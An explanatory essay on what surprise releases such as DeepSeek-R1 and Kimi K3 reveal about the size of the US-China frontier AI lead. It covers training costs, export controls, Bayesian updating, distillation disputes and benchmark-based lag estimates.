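# What Surprise AI Releases from Rivals, such as DeepSeek-R1, Tell Us about the Race and Its Risks

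## The January 2025 release and how to reason about it

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. People often describe their rivalry as a race. The *frontier lead* is the gap between the best models of one country or company and those of a rival, usually counted in months. Outsiders find it hard to measure because developers keep their strongest systems private for a time and disclose little about how they built them. A model that a rival publishes is one of the few pieces of evidence open to everyone. When it is much stronger than expected, governments, investors and competitors revise their view of the lead, and some of them may hurry. This worries AI safety researchers because a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to test less before it releases a model.

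The best-known surprise of this kind is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Charles Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a Stanford University analysis, that DeepSeek began in 2023 as a side project of Liang Wenfeng, who ran the hedge fund High-Flyer and had been collecting Nvidia chips since 2021. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, is a later example from July 2026.

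### Two releases in under four weeks

On 26 December 2024, about a month before R1, DeepSeek (2024) announced DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) placed V3 roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time. It reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800 processors, which at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour gives the later famous cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs.

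R1 followed on 20 January 2025, according to the release notice from DeepSeek (2025); some later accounts give dates that are off by a few days. R1 is a *reasoning model*, like OpenAI's o1, which DeepSeek set out to match. Such a model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, trying different approaches and checking its work, and it uses more computation on harder questions.

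Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1* how they got this behaviour out of V3. They gave V3's base version problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it attempt each one sixteen times. A program marked every attempt right or wrong. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If four of the sixteen attempts are right, for example, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (the score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation). Nobody had to write worked solutions for the model to copy. During this training an experimental version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers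 produced R1 by adding some examples of readable reasoning, a large set of general tasks and a further round of training by reward.

The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and the two were also close on competitive programming. R1 trailed o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (71.5% to 75.7%), and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). Guo and colleagues took the o1 figures from OpenAI's own reports because they had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote blind between two answers, provided some outside confirmation. By 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model after the site corrected for the style of the answers.

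DeepSeek also released R1 for free as an *open-weight model*, meaning that it published the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model. R1 is not fully open source, as the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) points out, because DeepSeek withheld its training data and part of its code. But the licence permits commercial use, and there is no practical way to recall weights that people have already downloaded. By September 2025, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

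The licence also allows *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek itself used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A company that copies a stronger model's answers can come close to it without being able to overtake it, so distillation matters when judging a lead. In January 2025 the press reported suspicions at OpenAI that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. According to a *Nature* article reprinted in Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers later told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, though they conceded that V3's web data contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, could not completely rule out copying, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that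 the published method was good enough without it. The replications are decent evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy OpenAI's outputs, but weaker evidence that no copying took place.

### The market fall

On Monday 27 January, a week after R1 and 32 days after V3, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. By mid-afternoon, the chipmaker Broadcom was also down over 19%, Oracle about 15%, and the power company Vistra more than a quarter, according to McKenna (2025), *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap as Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day.

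The fall in share prices does not seem to measure how much of the American lead had gone, because cheap training would hurt sellers of chips and power even if American models stayed just as far ahead. Vistra, for example, sells electricity and has no Chinese competitor. Its shares had soared because investors expected AI to need enormous data centres, and they fell when investors began to doubt this.

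The timing is also odd, because the cost figure had been public since December and specialists saw its importance at once. On 26 December the programmer Simon Willison quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who noted that V3 looked stronger than Meta's largest Llama 3 model with about an eleventh of the computing time. By late January the figure was also being misread. McKenna compared "under $6 million" with the reported cost of developing o1, but that figure covered V3's final training run. R1's own training cost, another $294,000 on top of V3's, became public only in September, so nobody outside DeepSeek knew it on the day of the crash.

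### Why Washington did not expect it

US *export controls*, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, were supposed to make a result like this difficult. The Commerce Department announced the main ones on 7 October 2022 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), citing China's weapons programmes, its military planning and its surveillance of its own citizens. Officials also wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to a briefing quoted in the law firm Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). When a Chinese model matched o1 barely two years later, some saw a failure of the policy. Mok sees a time lag instead, because Nvidia had designed the H800 chip to stay within the 2022 limits and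 Chinese firms had a year to buy it before Washington closed the gap in 2023. Mok also notes that DeepSeek itself named the shortage of computing power as its main constraint. Washington has since kept tightening the rules. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes new limits on remote access to advanced US chips, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that they reach third-party data centres outside China.

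The controls reflected a belief that the United States held a decisive advantage partly because its companies could afford computing budgets that nobody else could. Yasir Atalan describes this as the conventional wisdom in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. In the same month as R1, the White House announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. V3 was hard to reconcile with the belief in bigger budgets because, by Karpathy's comparison, a model that good was supposed to need around 16,000 chips, and DeepSeek had used 2,048. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's CSET suggest that a shortage of chips probably pushed DeepSeek towards some of its savings. That is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips. A cheap final training run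 also doesn't show that budgets are unimportant. Mok cites experts who told Reuters that the chips behind DeepSeek's earlier work could have cost over $1 billion.

### How far a release should move a belief

People who look at the same release can come away with opposite conclusions, so it helps to have a rule for how much it ought to count. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, supplies one. Suppose you want to know whether your neighbour is at home, and before looking you think it an even chance. When she is in, her light is on 90% of the time. When she is out, a timer still has it on 30% of the time. You look, and the light is on. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is, here 90 to 30, or 3. Bayes' rule says:

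odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Even odds become three to one, so your confidence that she is in should rise to 75%. If the window had been dark, the ratio would have been 10 to 70, and your confidence should have dropped to 12.5%.

You had a 60% chance of seeing a light and a 40% chance of seeing none. If you weight the two possible later beliefs by those chances, you get 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, which is the belief you started with. Your present belief must always equal the average of your possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, a rule called *conservation of expected evidence*. So if a lit window would make you more confident that she is in, a dark one must make you less confident. Here, the dark window is less likely and would change your belief more.

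An impressive release is weak evidence of a short American lead if it was nearly as likely under a long one. As an invented example, an analyst might have given a Chinese model as strong as R1 a 60% chance of appearing by January 2025 if the American lead was six months, and a 20% chance if it was two years. The ratio of those chances is 3, so R1 should shift her estimate noticeably toward the shorter lead. A colleague who would have said 60% and 50% has a ratio of only 1.2 and should barely revise his estimate. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on whether R1 was an *on-trend release*, one with the capability and cost that analysts would have predicted from past rates of progress.

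Commentary often fails to apply conservation of expected evidence. Anyone who treats a strong Chinese release as evidence that the lead is small must also treat months without one as evidence, perhaps weak, that it is large. An analyst who is sure that next year's releases will make the lead look smaller should lower their estimate of it now.

Atalan notes that, around the time DeepSeek released R1, three other Chinese laboratories announced models they said could match o1. You can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence only if, under each hypothesis, one does not make another more probable. Atalan thinks the Chinese government probably coordinated the announcements, which would make them weaker evidence than four separate surprises. His only evidence for this is the timing, and Mok thinks it unlikely that the state planned DeepSeek's rise.

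### From a release to a catastrophe

The concern about surprise releases reaches well past the state of the art. It runs along a chain:

release → frontier lead → competitive pressure → safety margin → catastrophe

A strong release suggests a smaller lead. A smaller lead creates *competitive pressure*, an actor's incentive to move faster because of what it believes about a rival. This pressure reduces the *safety margin*, the time, testing and restraint that a developer keeps between what it could release and what it judges safe to release. A smaller margin makes a *catastrophe* more likely, meaning here a civilisation-scale disaster caused by AI through loss of control, misuse or war between states. EUISS covers most of this chain in one sentence, from DeepSeek's ambitions through US-Chinese tension to unsafe models and systems that escape human control, but does not argue for the steps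 in between.

Each link can fail while the others hold. R1 could equal o1 while OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model, which would make the true lead longer than the public one. Public dates can also make the lead look longer than it was. DeepSeek used an R1-series model to improve V3, so it had such models in-house before it published either. A real loss of lead may produce no pressure if nobody notices it, or if the leader already assumed that its rival was close. A developer under pressure can raise *race intensity* (the degree to which actors actually speed up, spend or take risks in response to one another) by buying more chips and hiring more people, without dropping any safety tests. If it does drop tests, they may be ones that would not have caught the danger.

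If each of the four links has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. A 24% chance of catastrophe would be no reason for comfort, but someone who finds every link plausible can easily overestimate the chance that all of them hold. There is also a risk of misuse that would exist even if DeepSeek had no competitors, because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, people can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

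A release can change the race as well as provide evidence about it. DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that R1 might have inspired almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) in language models. American and Chinese laboratories could all read the paper, so publishing it may have sped everyone up without changing the size of the lead. A release can also cause racing simply by alarming people. If officials mistake an on-trend model for a leap, they feel real pressure to race even though the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

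Conservation of expected evidence means that a careful observer can't expect her estimate of the lead to shrink on average. But the principle applies only to beliefs, so it doesn't prevent releases from intensifying the race on average. If each strong release alarms competitors and the quiet months in between calm nobody, the race gets faster every year, whatever happens to the lead.

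## How surprising DeepSeek-R1 should have been

A release is surprising only relative to a forecast, so two people with different forecasts can be right to react differently to the same model. Kimi K3 is easy to judge because analysts had made a forecast. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that they had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, about half a year early. R1 is harder to judge because people had expectations about its ability, cost, release date and maker's nationality, and it departed from some of these expectations more than others.

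A release can also be surprising without being evidence about the size of the American lead. If an analyst gave R1 a 5% chance of appearing by January 2025 regardless of how large the lead was, its release should surprise her but not change her estimate of the lead.

### The case that DeepSeek was on trend

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made the best-known argument that specialists should have seen DeepSeek coming. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which he published within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares, starts from the fact that training a model of a given ability gets steadily cheaper as researchers find more efficient methods. In 2020 his team estimated the gain from better algorithms at 1.68-fold a year. By 2025, he guessed, costs were falling about 4-fold a year.

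He applied this to V3, the model whose cost had caused the stir, and compared it with American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a year of progress, a model as good as Sonnet should cost a quarter as much. But V3 was not as good as Sonnet. Amodei put it about 2-fold lower "on the scaling curve", meaning that the American developers could have matched it on half their training budget. So:

expected saving = 4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (lower quality) = 8

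V3 would therefore have been on trend if it had cost an eighth as much as year-old American models. Amodei gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and Sonnet may well have cost less than that, so he concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

Amodei's calculation is slightly unfair to DeepSeek because, by his own dates, V3 came 7 to 10 months after the American models it resembled, not a year. At his rate of a fourfold fall per year, costs would drop 2.2- to 3.2-fold in that time. His further factor of 2 brings the expected saving to 4.5- to 6.3-fold, so V3 would be on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million. That is a natural reading of "a few $10M's", so his conclusion still holds. But it depends on the fourfold rate. At the 2020 rate, the expected saving is only about threefold, and V3 is well ahead of trend. Amodei offered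 the fourfold rate as a guess and introduced the factor of 2 with "let's say", though he thought the latter was generous to V3.

### Six million dollars and 50,000 chips

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but objected that people were comparing the cost of one final training run with the billions that American companies spend on everything. An American company's final run costs a few tens of millions of dollars.

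*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open American model, gives an idea of how much the reported cost of a final training run leaves out. At $2 per chip-hour, the model's final training would cost $2.75 million, about half of V3's figure. But to choose one setting for a late stage of training, the team tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Those trials took about 37,000 chip-hours, about seven times the 5,000 that DeepSeek reported for V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined.

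Some people doubted DeepSeek's number altogether. Outsiders can check V3's size, as Amodei pointed out, but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. If the reported amount is right, the number is believable. V3 has a *mixture-of-experts* design, which means it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10²⁴, or roughly 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported.

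The same rule explains most of the famous gap between V3 and Meta's largest Llama 3 model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the Llama model's training time as 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times V3's. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, but it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. DeepSeek pushed mixture of experts further than anyone had before, which Amodei called a genuine innovation, but the basic idea was years old. People who took Llama as the American standard were comparing V3 with an expensive design. They had few other figures to use, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish their costs. This secrecy probably caused some of the surprise in January 2025.

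There was a similar dispute about DeepSeek's chips. The company trained V3 on 2,048 chips, but Amodei cited a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which he could not confirm, that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion. If the report is true, DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the major American AI companies, which makes its strong model less surprising. In interviews Amodei had called them all H100s, which the export controls had always banned. He later corrected this to a mix of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s, which were still legal. The mix matters because DeepSeek could only have got H100s by smuggling. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

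Amodei did not think that the export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's efficiency. But Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same week, argued that the controls may be speeding China up because its engineers are learning to work more efficiently. DeepSeek's chief executive had already said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that the company was not much more constrained than its American rivals. Both men could be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but too few for what it wanted to build next.

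### Why R1 followed so quickly

Amodei found R1 much less interesting than V3 as engineering. OpenAI had already shown that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning when it released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The method was so new that nobody had spent much on it, and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which, for a short time, any company with a good base model could make a good reasoning model. He guessed that R1 had cost very little once V3 existed. DeepSeek later confirmed this when it gave a figure of $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3.

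*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that DeepSeek was one of several laboratories that followed o1 within months, sometimes with several times less computation. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 used 4 × 10²⁵. R1 arrived so quickly partly because catching up was easier at that time, so it would have been a mistake to expect the next Chinese model to follow its American counterpart as quickly.

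Amodei expected the crossover to end soon, as companies began to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning. He was partly right. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that K3 brought open models closer to the frontier than at any time since R1, which implies that they had fallen further behind in between. But K3 narrowed the gap again after the easy gains were over. Lambert describes R1 as a very quick switch to a new kind of model, and K3 as known methods carried out well at scale. Moonshot claims that K3 turns computation into ability 2.5 times more efficiently than K2, released a year earlier. That is unremarkable by Amodei's 4-fold yardstick, but K3 still came half a year sooner than the analysts had forecast.

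### Objections to the on-trend argument

Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and gains if customers and investors regard a rival's achievement as ordinary. He was also defending export controls, which he supports because he wants democracies to stay ahead, and which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Only Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. Still, his position gave him access to costs that most commentators could only guess at, and he did say that V3 should have made people take notice in December.

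He also drew his trend line after the release, so it wasn't a prediction that could have turned out wrong. With a rate anywhere from 1.68 to 4 and a loose estimate of quality, quite a wide range of costs would have fitted the trend.

A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked why Amodei's essay never mentioned R1-Zero, the experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error alone. The team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test thought R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The essay doesn't help to decide whether American laboratories already knew that trial and error was enough. If they did, R1-Zero is little evidence about their lead; otherwise, DeepSeek discovered something before them.

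Amodei himself supplies the objection that matters most for the American lead. A cost trend can predict that someone will train a model like V3 for about $6 million around the end of 2024, but not that the company will be Chinese. Amodei called it "geopolitically significant" that the first company to demonstrate an expected cost reduction was, for the first time, Chinese. If the United States had a long lead, one would expect American companies to reach each point on the curve first. They may have done so in private, since Amodei says they were achieving the usual reductions too. But his calculation mainly shows that V3's cost was weak evidence of a sudden jump in technology, and it leaves open how likely a Chinese company was to get there first.

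### A worked update

An example with invented numbers can show how much depends on that question. In autumn 2024, an analyst assigns probabilities to three possibilities for the American lead. For each, she estimates the chance that a Chinese company will release a model as strong and as cheap as DeepSeek's by the end of January.

| American lead | Belief before | Chance of such a release | Belief after a release | Belief after no release |
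|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 months | 50% | 10% | 22% | 58% |
| 6 to 12 months | 35% | 30% | 46% | 32% |
| Under 6 months | 15% | 50% | 33% | 10% |

Multiplying each prior belief by the chance beside it gives 0.050, 0.105 and 0.075, which add up to 0.23, the overall chance she gave to a release. Dividing each product by 0.23 gives her beliefs after a release, shown in the fourth column (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). The last column uses the same method with the chances of no release, 90%, 70% and 50%, which give a total of 0.77.

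Her updated beliefs, weighted by the probability of each outcome, should average to her starting beliefs (conservation of expected evidence). For the longest lead, 0.23 × 21.7% + 0.77 × 58.4% = 50%, which matches her starting belief. The other two rows also match, averaging to 35% and 15%.

Her colleague starts from the same beliefs but thinks such a release would be on trend. He gives it a 40% chance under the longest lead, 45% under the middle one and 50% under the shortest. After the release, his beliefs in the three leads shift from 50%, 35% and 15% to 46%, 36% and 17%. These are small changes, whereas the analyst's belief in a long lead fell by more than half.

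Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about how easily a Chinese company could have produced V3 and R1 while the Americans were more than a year ahead. The analyst seems closer to the truth, because a Chinese company had never been first in this way. But her 10% is probably too low, because costs were falling and o1 had already shown what was possible.

### Ways to misread the evidence

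V3 and R1 were not independent surprises, since DeepSeek used each in making the other. In January, the analyst should therefore estimate how likely R1 was given that V3 existed. If she says 60%, 65% and 70% for the three leads, R1 raises her belief in a lead of under six months only from 33% to 35%. An easy mistake is to apply the table she used for V3 in December again to R1, which counts them as separate surprises and raises that belief to 51%.

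People also tend to notice impressive releases and overlook the periods without one. Suppose two periods had already passed without a strong Chinese release, though one was as likely in each as in the table. If the analyst counted those periods, she would give the shortest lead a 17% probability after a release in the third. If she ignored them, she would give it 33%. There is also direct evidence against a short lead. Only months before K3, Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, said that the gap with the United States may actually be widening, according to Epoch AI.

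Developers choose what to release and when, which complicates the inference further. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a 20%, 60% or 100% chance of building a strong enough model under the three leads, and publishes half of such models whatever the lead is, which gives the 10%, 30% and 50% in the table. A release is then as strong evidence about the lead as it would be if the laboratory published everything, but the lack of a release is weaker evidence. If the laboratory published everything, no release in January would rule out a lead of under six months. Since it might be holding a model back, she should still give that lead a 10% chance.

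The choice to publish may depend on the lead. According to Lambert, Chinese laboratories originally released their models openly because they needed adoption, attention and feedback. A company that is far behind needs these most. If such a company published every strong model, the analyst's 10% would become 20%, so a release would favour the shortest lead over the longest by 2.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1.

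Developers also choose how to present a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that Moonshot ran all of K3's published tests at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens than similar tests of the leading American models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that an independent British test found K3's hacking skills far behind the frontier. American companies also keep some of their best models for internal use. Public scores can therefore understate the American lead, both by making a rival's model look stronger than it is and by leaving out some of the best American models.

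### How much of the progress came from copying

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, makes a strong release by a rival more likely even when the leader is far ahead, because a better model's outputs are better training data. If the possibility of distillation raises the analyst's estimate of the chance of a release under the longest lead from 10% to 20%, she should give that lead a probability of 36% after the release, instead of 22%. Her estimate of the lead therefore depends partly on how much Chinese companies have gained from American models' outputs.

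Training on R1's answers can greatly improve a smaller model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME, against R1's 79.8%. Smaller models fell much further short, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, over a broad range of tasks, distillation can save several-fold on computation but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so by this estimate distillation would narrow such a gap without closing it.

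No one has proved that R1 owed much to OpenAI, but the evidence about later models is more specific. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concludes that much of China's rapid progress depends on American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as proof that export controls don't work. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells American models and supports the controls.

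Lambert answered in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used for Olmo 3, and he thought it could meaningfully improve a model. But he did not consider it crucial, because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires a model to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that outputs from frontier models are a useful start for training in reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

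The argument resumed over K3. A week after the release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry replied that there was no evidence for the charge and that many American companies distil Chinese models. The ministry also stressed how soon Chinese models follow American ones, presumably because this leaves little time for copying. Lambert thinks distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to K3, and Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled". The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of copying,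 but training less on those subjects would produce the same weaknesses.

On this evidence, copying probably gave Chinese companies real help but was not the main reason for their progress. A distilled model is just as useful, or as dangerous, to the people who run it as one that its maker developed independently. But it is weaker evidence that its maker could take the lead, because copying mostly helps a company catch up. As a possible exception, Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus, from which he thinks Anthropic had distilled it. He still considers it unlikely that a Chinese company will pass the American frontier this way.

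It is also becoming harder to tell which model a lab used as a teacher. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers. A Chinese lab that lost all access to Claude and GPT could still train on their outputs, so cutting it off might extend the American lead by less than one would expect from the accusations.

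## How large the United States lead is and how it has changed

In autumn 2024 the analyst in the worked example had to guess how likely each size of American lead was. She would have more to go on now, because several organisations have since measured it. Most of their estimates for 2026 fall between four and eight months. Yet the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "lead", which people use for at least five things:

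- how many months earlier American companies released a model as good as China's best
- how far apart the best models' scores are on a given day
- how much computing capacity each country has
- how much better companies' unreleased models are than their public ones
- how many people and businesses use each country's models (adoption)

R1 gave outsiders good evidence of the United States' lead in months and in test scores, because anyone could run it and compare it with o1. It was poor evidence of computing capacity, because a country can spare the roughly 2,000 chips used to train V3, R1's base model, whether it has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. R1 provided no evidence about the models OpenAI was keeping private, and on the day of its release nobody knew how many people would use it.

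### Months behind on benchmarks

Researchers measure the lead in months by finding when an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese model. This requires putting all models on one scale, which is difficult because no single test is both hard enough for today's models and easy enough for those of 2023. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. It found that since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

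R1 scored 139 on the index. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134, and o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1, scored 141. DeepSeek then fell further behind. Its V3.2 model of December 2025 scored 145, below the 147 that OpenAI's o3 had reached in April, so by then DeepSeek was more than seven months behind. The margin of error for V3.2 runs from 141 to 147, and the best American score was rising by about a point a month, so the estimated lag could be off by around three months in either direction.

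For 2026, Epoch AI gives a shorter lag, but it measures open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but the best Chinese model is sometimes closed, so the Chinese lag could be shorter still. However, the lag looks slightly longer than four months when individual models are compared. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and the first American model to score higher, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier. GPT-5.5 also scored 8 points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months before it.

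In November 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model to date, but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI did not estimate the gap in months, and the gap varied a great deal by subject. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, but on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, it scored 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

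R1 had the same weakness to a greater degree. In CAISI's tests, it scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro and 16.7% on Cybench. Comparing it directly with GPT-5 would be unfair, because GPT-5 came out seven months later. But R1's own scores show that anyone who judged it by its exam results in January 2025 would have overestimated its ability at long practical tasks.

### How CAISI arrives at eight months

CAISI did give a figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and:

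chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It then rescales the abilities so that each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success.

V4 scored 800 points on this scale, and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 13 times V4's, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. CAISI converted the gap into months by drawing a trend line through each country's best models, and the American line is about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. This is consistent with V4 performing about as well as GPT-5, which was then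 about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of two months, because V4 is level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on them. The other six months come from the choice of tests. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, but these contests are now too easy to separate the two. The gap is much larger on tests that DeepSeek did not report. V4 scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a non-public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and 44% to 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

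The answers to CAISI's private tests are unlikely to have leaked into V4's training data, but outsiders cannot check the results. CAISI also belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and that department has a stake in how far behind China appears to be.

The estimated lag also depends on the mix of subjects. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, and V4 did badly on both. For the hacking test, CAISI ran only some of the problems and used its statistical model to estimate the overall score. A suite with more science and less hacking would probably have produced a shorter lag. The formula also represents each model's ability as a single number. That is reasonable for a model about equally good at everything, but V4 was close to the best in mathematics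 and far behind in hacking.

CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, so it can't have chosen tests because V4 failed them, though a suite can favour American models without anyone intending it. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure that it was running V4 properly. The best reason to take the eight-month estimate seriously is that Epoch AI, which is not part of the government, found a similar average with its own index.

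### Tests of hacking ability

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, but only in hacking. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The higher figure comes from *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.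 V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best American model at hacking even when it was new.

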